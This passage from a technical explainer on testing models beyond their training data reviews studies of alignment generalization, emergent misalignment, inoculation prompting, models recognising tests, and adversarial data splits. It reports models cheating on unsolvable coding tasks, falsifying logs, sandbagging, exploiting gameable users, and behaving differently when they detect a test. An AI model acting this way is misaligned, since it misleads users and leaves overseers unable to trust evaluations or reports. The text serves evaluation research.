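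Developers can also redefine success so that fewer cases are impossible. Suppose Lava World had a "stop" action with a penalty of 8 points. With λ = −10, every level would then be feasible, because a policy could always stop, and no goal would drop out of the test. But during training, a minimax adversary could still put the goal in the lava every time, and the policy would learn to stop at once without looking for it. Developers can therefore reasonably limit the adversary to reachable goals during training and still include unreachable ones in the test. The policy would need some other training in when to stop, since the adversary would never have given it an unreachable goal.

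Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little.

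## Alignment training tested near and far from its training data

Engineers who test a robot on new floors can list most of what varies between floors and measure some of it, such as friction, but nobody has an agreed list of that kind for alignment. Developers train a language model on examples of good conduct and then claim that its "alignment generalizes", meaning it will also behave well in situations unlike those examples. The target population P is then every situation in which the model might act. These situations include exam-style questions, conversations with distressed users and programming jobs in which the model works alone for hours, and new products keep adding to them.

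Testers also have to decide what counts as behaving well. One might look for lies and another for flattery or sabotage, and a model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Readers can't tell from the label "out-of-distribution" which test data or which behavior the testers chose. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several ways of aligning LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023. They defined the generalization gap as the score on data like the training data minus the score on out-of-distribution data. For safety, their out-of-distribution data were two published collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. A small gap on these is decent evidence that a method handles harmful prompts from other collections, but no evidence about whether the model would falsify a log to finish a job.

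### Stories about well-behaved AI

Language models learn first from a huge body of text (pretraining), then often from a smaller, better selection (midtraining), and finally from examples and feedback that turn them into assistants (post-training). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what its pretraining text says about AI. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model learned from ordinary text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems facing a temptation, such as a chance to deceive their developers. The AI resists the temptation in one model's documents and gives in to it in the other's.

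The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts on AI safety and 1,503 from textbooks on the subject. Tice and colleagues then generated the training documents from the article and podcast questions, with an average of about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question. They generated none from the textbook questions.

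| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The 9% on the article questions comes from a test very close to the training data, because the model had read thousands of accounts of an AI making the right choice in nearly the same situation. The textbook questions are better evidence of generalization. On those, the aligned documents lowered misaligned choices by 34 points, almost as much as the 36 points on the article questions, while the small effect of the misaligned documents disappeared.

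Even the textbook questions are fairly close to the training data, though. They have the same two-choice format, the same author and many of the same themes, and all four models had practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining. Tice and colleagues call their questions simplistic and explain that models of this size can't handle long tasks with tools. In one quite different test, they found that aligned documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

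### The same documents, tested further away

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a follow-up with tests further from the training data. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), trained another on 230,000 misaligned documents, and skipped this step for the third.

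All three versions then went through the same post-training, which taught them to reason through math and coding problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The versions did not differ significantly on hard science questions or programming problems, so differences in their behavior are unlikely to be due to a difference in general ability.

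On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version with aligned documents chose best and the one with misaligned documents chose worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions, and smaller on both than in the original study. But the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare, because OpenAI's post gives about 60% and 75% aligned answers for the original misaligned and aligned models, while Tice and colleagues' figures for article questions before post-training work out to 49% and 91%.

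The next seven tests were chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to draw out deception, a scenario that gives the model a strong motive for blackmail, and the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, a set of difficult trade-offs that affect people's well-being. On five of the seven, it made little difference whether the model was trained on documents about good AI or bad AI. The documents about good AI gave better results on blackmail, and the documents about bad AI gave better results on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark. On every chat test, both versions did at least as well as the version trained without either set of documents.

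OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help by making the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaves. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, their model trained on documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, though more than the one trained on documents about aligned AI.

In the agentic tests, the model acts through tools over many steps. Some tests check whether it secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose, and others use coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating. The version trained on the aligned documents did best on two of these tests, including one about falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking a long document. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

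A developer could have reported any one of these results alone.

| Test | Result | Headline it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | Aligned documents best, misaligned worst | Alignment midtraining works |
| Blackmail scenario | Aligned documents best | It works under real temptation |
| Alignment Generalization Benchmark | Misaligned documents best | Stories about bad AI make models safer |
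| Average of chat tests | Both kinds similar, and better than none | Any reading about alignment helps |
| Average of agentic tests | No significant difference | Alignment midtraining does nothing |

All five headlines would describe the same three models. The post reports every test and presents the outcome as an early negative result. That reading is right if P includes agents at work.

Later training may have erased part of the effect on the distant tests, and 340 million tokens may be too few. Neither explanation fully accounts for the negative result, because the same models still differed on the multiple-choice questions after the same later training. A test's distance from the training data must therefore matter too. But training on more tokens, or on a different kind of document, might have changed the results on the distant tests. Each version was also trained only once, so the odd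 results on single tests could be due to chance.

### Environments that reverse a result

Models often keep learning after their safety training, for instance from users' ratings, and may learn to give bad advice to users who reward it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied how well models resist this. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they liked short-sighted answers such as encouragement to take up smoking. The other half preferred sound advice. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers to gameable users became.

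The experiments used three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapist whose clients have continuing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot, and users ask about a harmful activity they haven't tried before. In Political QA, users want to hear their own opinions confirmed. The correlation between a model's size and its harmful exploitation of gameable users was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in Political QA. A developer who tested only in Therapy Talk would conclude that larger models are safer, even though they tended to exploit gameable users more in the other two environments.

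To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues turned Action Advice into something like Therapy Talk one step at a time. Casting the chatbot as a therapist removed the positive correlation with model size. Telling the model that certain users were vulnerable had a small and unreliable further effect. The correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem better at heeding explicit warnings, but also at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

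The evidence about safety training is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Therapy Talk, the researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Safety training therefore seems to have protected users in that environment. The study doesn't make this comparison in the other two environments, so it does not establish that safety training caused harm there.

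Existing safety benchmarks mostly failed to predict which models would exploit users. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Less sycophantic models exploited users less in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87) and perhaps in Political QA (−0.57, not statistically significant), but not in Therapy Talk (+0.31). Better scores on a discrimination benchmark went with less exploitation in Therapy Talk and more in Political QA. With seven benchmarks, three environments and only 11 models, one correlation would probably reach significance by chance.

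Testing the models before this training would not have predicted their later exploitation either. Three of the Qwen models showed no measurable exploitation beforehand but differed widely in how much they exploited afterward.

### Questions that bring out misalignment

In the cases so far, a convenient test would make a model look safer than it is. Researchers who want to demonstrate a danger can make a model look less safe than it is if they choose questions that bring the danger out. Research on emergent misalignment is open to this error. This research began when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes advocating the eradication of humanity.

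Many later studies reuse eight open-ended questions from that early work, such as what the model would do as world leader, or simply "hey, I'm bored". Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, defends them as "validated across multiple EM studies". They are validated in the sense that misaligned models reliably give bad answers to them. That is a good reason to use them for detecting the effect, but the rate of bad answers need not be typical of other questions. (A later section covers a larger set of questions that the original researchers fixed in advance.)

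In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and had another model score its answers from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (harmless). The average score was 48 on the original questions, 68 on a sample of ordinary user questions, and 22 on 320 questions from a benchmark of harmful behaviour. A reader who saw only the first score would greatly overestimate the harm in ordinary use. The score for ordinary use also depends on the choice of questions, which three language models made up for the study.

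The original questions can also miss harm. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 results for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test items from the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice shows nothing emergent when it gives more of it. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

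Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

Δ is the increase in the misbehaviour rate divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 60% to 72% gives Δ = 12/40 = 0.3.

Misalignment rates on the eight original questions predicted the overall amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of Δ over all eight behaviours, but poorly predicted which behaviours changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on flawed mathematics also produced a rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

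Some of these shifts look larger than they are because the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so a modest rise closed much of the remaining gap to 100%. Domingues and colleagues also ran each fine-tuning only once, and they compared a change in behaviour with a rate measured only after fine-tuning. Still, someone who cares about deception can't rely on a score of zero on the eight questions.

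### Prompts that differ between training and testing

Adding a few words to a test prompt can affect the result as much as the choice of questions. Saxena fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice alone. Every training prompt asked the model to put its reply between start and end tags, an instruction unrelated to medicine. When Saxena asked the eight standard questions without that instruction, 0% to 1% of answers were misaligned. With it, 12.2% to 22.8% were. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the effect in one model but left it far above zero.

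A company that ran only the standard test on one of these models would therefore find almost nothing wrong. Misalignment was less contained for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

This dependence on prompts complicates research on inoculation prompting, a method for keeping a model from learning a bad habit in its training data. Suppose developers want a model to answer in French, but all their training examples are playful as well as French. During training, they add a prompt that asks for playful answers. Because the prompt already calls for playfulness, the model is less likely to learn to be playful in general. The developers then test the model without the prompt to see whether it still answers playfully.

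Removing the prompt also makes the test less like the training, which alone can weaken anything the model learned. Researchers who repeated seven such experiments checked for this by training some models with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus. In five of the seven, the irrelevant prompt also suppressed some of the learned behaviour. Inoculation prompts often also suppressed habits that developers wanted to keep.

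As an invented example, suppose that 20% of a model's answers are misaligned after ordinary training, 4% after training with an inoculation prompt and 12% after training with an irrelevant prompt. Without the irrelevant prompt for comparison, researchers would credit inoculation with the whole 16-point drop. If the two effects add up, half of the drop comes from the change of prompt between training and testing. That half may disappear when a user writes something like the training prompt.

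The researchers also varied the wording of the inoculation prompt, using thousands of versions so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one phrase. This usually restored much of the wanted habit, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted one. They concluded that inoculation is a real effect and that the change of prompt accounts for part of the published results, but they could not say how much. In one of the seven experiments, irrelevant prompts strengthened what the model had learned. Most of these results come from a single training run on a fairly small model.

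### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use in that the model can detect that it is being tested. This matters most for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published a set of tests for anti-scheming training that look for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. OpenAI's midtraining experiment included part of this set in its agentic tests. Schoen's team noticed that the output of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes included remarks that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often the model misbehaved.

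In March 2026, OpenAI traced o3's habit of recognising alignment tests back through its training. On the anti-scheming tests, the share of answers in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% while o3 was learning to solve problems, before any safety training. None of the training tasks were about alignment. OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for any reasoning about graders or overseers who are not part of the scenario.

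The post also compares the model late in that problem-solving training with the released version, which had since gone through alignment training. In the Log Falsification test, the model records values that exceed a limit and is under pressure to alter them. In the Sandbagging QA test, it finds out that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking its own deployment.

| Test | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released o3 | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released o3 |
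| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log Falsification | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

An evaluator who ran only Log Falsification would report that o3's later training almost eliminated misconduct, while one who ran only Sandbagging QA would report a sixfold increase. Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons or just to keep its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two. These figures describe o3's ordinary training, but any good result from anti-scheming training raises the same doubt.

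*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models recognise tests by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The models' AUC for ranking test transcripts above real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so models released since are probably better still.

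This measurement also depends on the choice of test data. Li and colleagues found that transcripts of Claude models look more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, whichever model is judging. The source of the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in their scores and could change which model ranked highest. The wording of the question also mattered, as a fixed set of questions that an earlier study had tuned on one model underestimated other models' AUC by up to 0.08.

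Ordinary tests are often very easy for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests, including the anti-scheming ones, as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording.

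If almost every test case looks like a test and about 95% of real conversations don't, the test has missed about 95% of P in this respect. In the earlier formula for inflation, w(S − m), w would then be about 0.95. The reported score would be off by almost the full difference between how the model scores when it suspects a test and how it scores when it doesn't.

The size of that difference is disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. The finding about o3 and a case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) suggest a larger effect. In that case, an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because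 the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The size of the effect probably varies between models and tests, so developers need to measure it each time.

### Tests built from real usage

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from what users do. The UK's AI Security Institute summarises tasks from real deployments and runs them in its own test environment, according to its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). This also helps its researchers tell whether a model is reacting to the task or to the environment.

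Williams and colleagues at OpenAI stay closer to the original conversations. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. They don't select prompts by difficulty, so the sample represents P as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

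GPT-5.2 showed about as many signs of recognising a test in these simulated conversations as in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on three measures. Across several releases, Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 54%. Challenging prompts can reveal that a failure is possible, but here they were poor predictors of whether it was becoming more common.

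The forecasts of actual rates were rougher, generally falling within a factor of two to five of the truth. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and they expect these differences to be fixable.

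Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. The researchers had a language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, with access to the original code and records of past responses. When another model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The transcripts came from OpenAI's own employees, so other companies' agents may be harder to imitate.

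Outside researchers have no access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, they could still predict which of two models would misbehave more often, but with only 64% accuracy.

The main experiments also left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and any conversation with an attached file. Past conversations can't include uses that only a more capable model will make possible. And like any representative test, a simulation can miss rare failures.

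## Choosing the hardest test cases on purpose

A random sample of real use will usually miss rare failures, and developers who pick difficult cases by hand may overlook the ones their system can't handle. They can instead write a rule for what makes a case hard and let a program find the cases that fit it. Suppose the hospital robot's engineers have measured the friction of 500 floors. If they train the robot on the 450 with the best grip and test it on the other 50, the test will contain the slipperiest floors they know of, whether or not they expect the robot to cope with them.

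The engineers no longer choose each floor individually, but they still supply the 500 floors and decide that friction is what matters. How much the test improves depends on what the program searches and what it optimises.

### Splits that make the test unlike the training data

An adversarial split divides the data to make the test as hard, or as different from the training data, as possible. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tried two such splits on seven language tasks and checked the results against new text.

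The length-based split puts the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set, so every test sentence is longer than anything the model trained on. The maximum-distance split represents each sentence as a point in space and is meant to maximize the Wasserstein distance between the test and training sets, which is the average distance that the points in one set would have to travel to match the other. Finding the best split would take far too much computing, so a program picks a sentence at random and puts its nearest neighbours in the test set. The model trains on the rest. The reported results are averages over five repetitions of this procedure.

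The new samples came from sources where users would expect a model to work, such as another news agency's articles or the next day's tweets. Because some samples are easier to guess than others, most scores are error reductions, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the model's score and b is the score from random guessing. A perfect model gets 1, and a model no better than guessing gets 0.

| Task | Random split | Length-based split | Maximum-distance split | New samples |
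| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detect which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detect swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Write headlines (compared with copying the text) | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predict emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classify news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
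| Rate translations (error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. Length-based splits still overestimated it on five and maximum-distance splits on four, although both are meant to be harsh. The mean squared gap between estimated and actual performance was 0.030 with random splits, 0.015 with length-based splits and 0.011 with maximum-distance splits. Nearly all of the improvement from random to maximum-distance splits comes from the two detection tasks, so it may not carry over to other kinds of task.

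Random splits can also favour the wrong model. Søgaard and colleagues removed the last layer of their part-of-speech model, and its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952. On new text, the smaller model scored slightly higher, at 0.930 against 0.927.

### A conflicting result in 19 languages

Liu and Dorr (2024) recommend the opposite in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. Their models divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". For each of 19 languages, Liu and Dorr set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a "new" sample. They then split the remaining words into training and test parts, either randomly or by maximising the Wasserstein distance between the two parts. The table gives the average scores of their best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

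| How they chose the new sample | How they split the rest | Score on the split's test part | Score on the new sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly | Randomly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Randomly | Adversarially | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | Randomly | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When the new sample was random, the random split predicted the score almost perfectly, as expected, because both samples came from the same pool. Liu and Dorr wanted data from other sources but could not find any for these languages. When the new sample was adversarial, the random split overestimated the score by 0.15 and the adversarial split by 0.08. The two papers therefore conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because a random split is right for future data that resemble the pool but too optimistic for data that don't.

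The last column shows a drawback of adversarial splits. Models trained after a random split scored higher on both kinds of new sample than models trained after an adversarial split, probably because an adversarial split withholds a distinctive part of the data from training. A developer can avoid this by retraining on all the data after the test, but then the developer has tested a slightly different model from the one users get.

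### Easier and harder splits of the same images

Distances between points can be hard to interpret. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) instead used categories that people understand. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader categories, trained models on some classes in each group, and tested them on others. In one task, a model learns the category "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then must recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs.

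When the members were divided at random, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 92.4% on familiar members to 58.2% on new ones in a task with 17 categories of living things. In a task with 26 categories of objects, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 41.8%.

Santurkar and colleagues could also adjust the difficulty, because they had arranged the classes in a tree with similar classes on the same branch. For an easier split, they trained and tested on different classes from the same branch. For a harder one, they tested on classes from branches distant from those used in training. Accuracy on familiar members was about the same whichever split they used, but accuracy on new members varied a great deal and was lowest with the hardest split. A developer who reports only that a model "recognises unseen breeds" omits how different those breeds were from the ones in training,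 which largely determines the score.

### Splits that exploit a network's shortcuts

The rules in those studies describe the data without accounting for what is hard for the model. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) built splits around the patterns that a network learns most easily.

The method starts with an agreement score, which measures how often two networks agree about new images after training on the same images and yes-or-no labels from different random starting points. The labels can be arbitrary. Agreement is near chance when they are random, because there is no pattern to learn, and high when they are sensible, such as "animal" or "not animal". A program then searches for other labellings with high agreement. Several that it found seem to depend on colour, such as whether an image contains a lot of blue.

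Let h(x) be the human label of image x and d(x) the label that the program discovered. The adversarial split is

training set = {x : h(x) = d(x)}, test set = {x : h(x) ≠ d(x)}

Suppose h separates vehicles from animals and d separates blue images from orange ones. The images and labels are unaltered, but the network trains only on blue vehicles and orange animals, so it can classify every training image correctly by colour alone. The test consists of orange vehicles and blue animals, which a network that relied on colour gets wrong.

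| Dataset | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy with an adversarial split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA (is the person blond?) | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 29% |

For CelebA and ImageNet, Atanov and colleagues skipped the search and used the labels that a network with random weights produces. Even these labels were enough to mislead a trained network.

The experiment shows that a network will often follow the shortcut when the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well. The low scores do not predict accuracy in use. In the two-label version, the training set contains no exceptions to the shortcut, which would be very unusual in normally collected data. A developer could use the experiment to learn which shortcuts to look for, then check whether the real training data contain them.

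### Accuracy on the line

Each test that uses a new split requires another training run. Testers can also search the results of already trained models for cases where a reassuring pattern fails.

One such pattern is accuracy on the line. Researchers test many models on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and plot one accuracy against the other. On many datasets, the points lie close to a rising line. More exactly, there are numbers a and ε such that every model f satisfies

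|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If ε is small and a is positive, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. Accuracies on the old and rebuilt ImageNet tests followed this pattern.

Researchers drew strong conclusions from the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) quotes one team's suggestion that developers could focus on a single measure of accuracy, and another's advice to pursue robustness mainly by reducing in-distribution error. Many also took the pattern as a sign that spurious correlations, features that help on data like the training data but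 mislead elsewhere, are rare in practice. If all this were true, developers could use tests on familiar conditions to support claims about new ones.

A small example shows how an average can produce the line while hiding the opposite pattern. Suppose three models identify animals in 60 daylight photographs and 40 night photographs from a new location. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Daylight photographs | Night photographs | All 100 |
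| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 45% | 63% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Overall accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, so the models are on the line. At night, the best model on familiar data is the worst.

### Searching for the images that reverse the pattern

In the example, the time of day identifies the group where the pattern reverses. Real datasets often have no such label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, which looks for these groups using only the models' right and wrong answers. It works as follows:

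1. Train N varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy. The study used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
2. Test every model on all d out-of-distribution examples. Record the results in a matrix Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 otherwise.
3. Choose how many examples, S, to select. A list s of zeros and ones marks the selected examples, so model i's accuracy on them is (Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ)/S.
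4. Find the s that makes the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Checking every possible selection would be impossible, so the program lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the whole list gradually. It minimises

correlation + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

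where the second term penalises selections of the wrong size. Step 5 is essential. With tens of thousands of examples to choose from, a program could find a selection that reverses the pattern for one set of models by luck.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. On all 71,433 images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60.

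The size of the reversal varied widely between datasets. The table gives the largest selection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest selection with a reversal | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
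| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls. Random selections of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, so reducing the number of examples did not cause the reversal. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so selecting for difficulty alone was not enough to cause the reversal. Selecting the images farthest from the training data, as measured by a separate network, was not enough either. The X-ray result held, though more weakly, when the search used one family of network designs and the final check used another.

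### How much the reversal means

A negative correlation means that accuracy on the selected X-rays falls consistently as models improve on familiar data, but the fall may be small. Suppose each extra point of in-distribution accuracy lowers accuracy by c points on the selected 77% of X-rays and raises it by g points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy still rises if 0.23g is greater than 0.77c, which requires the gain on the other images to be more than 3.3 times the loss on the selected ones.

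The images that cause the reversal could make up far less than 77% of the X-rays, so it would be wrong to conclude that better models do worse on 77% of them. The program can reach the required size by adding many images that every model classifies correctly, since these raise all the models' scores in the same way and leave the correlation almost unchanged.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. One category of these conditions was present in 68% of the selected images, compared with 61% of the full set. The finding undermines the inference from accuracy on the line, which is that models that do better on familiar data will also do better on new data. A hospital that chose the model with the best overall score could be choosing one that does worse for these patients.

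### The choice of models can hide the same reversal

OODSelect varies the examples and keeps the models fixed. Teney and colleagues showed that the choice of models can matter just as much. They tested tumour-detection classifiers on tissue slides from hospitals that were not in the training data.

They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and produced 1,000 models by retraining the last layer of each network many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. They made thousands more with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalises them for relying on the same features. Among models built on the same original network, higher in-distribution accuracy often went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

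They then discarded most of these models, keeping only the ordinary ones trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling pattern disappeared. The remaining models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy, but their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely, as in an earlier large study that had found no trade-off. That study included many network designs, but Teney and colleagues argue that different designs often behave alike.

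They found some degree of reversal in four of five further datasets. They can't say how common such reversals are in general, since they set out to find counterexamples. But reversals are hard to notice because many teams keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution accuracy. If the most robust version scores slightly lower on familiar data, the team discards it before testing it on anything else.

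### The worst levels out of ten thousand

Researchers who train policies in simulators have usually tested them on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that these levels are arbitrary. A good score on them is little evidence of general performance, and it doesn't test the main claim made for many of these training methods, which is that the policy copes with the worst solvable levels.

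Their alternative uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, to report the average success rate on the worst α% of levels. They generate 10,000 random levels and require only that each has a route to the goal, which excludes impossible levels without relying on any policy's results. They run the policy ten times on each level, pick out the α% with the lowest success rates, and run it again on those levels to get the final score. With α at 100, this is the ordinary average, and smaller values limit the score to the levels where the policy succeeds least often.

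In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes, the two tests gave different results. Most training methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes. On the worst of the random mazes, Sampling for Learnability (SFL) did significantly better than every other method. SFL favours levels that the policy solves only sometimes. A developer who used only the hand-designed mazes would have had no reason to prefer SFL.

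In a more realistic simulation of a single wheeled robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full set of random levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. In a third environment, where the rules of the task also vary, SFL did better on both the worst cases and the usual test.

Rutherford and colleagues invented both SFL and the test that favours it, so results from other teams are especially informative. Gilewicz and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to their walking robots. On the worst quarter of Barkour's easier levels, an adapted version of SFL succeeded 19.4% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the best method. SFL can therefore score poorly on the CVaR test, and its advantage does not extend to every kind of robot.

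### Why the worst scores look worse than they are

Rutherford's team ran the policy again on its worst levels because picking the worst of several noisy results makes a score too low. This is the reverse of the error described in an earlier section, where reporting the best result inflates the score.

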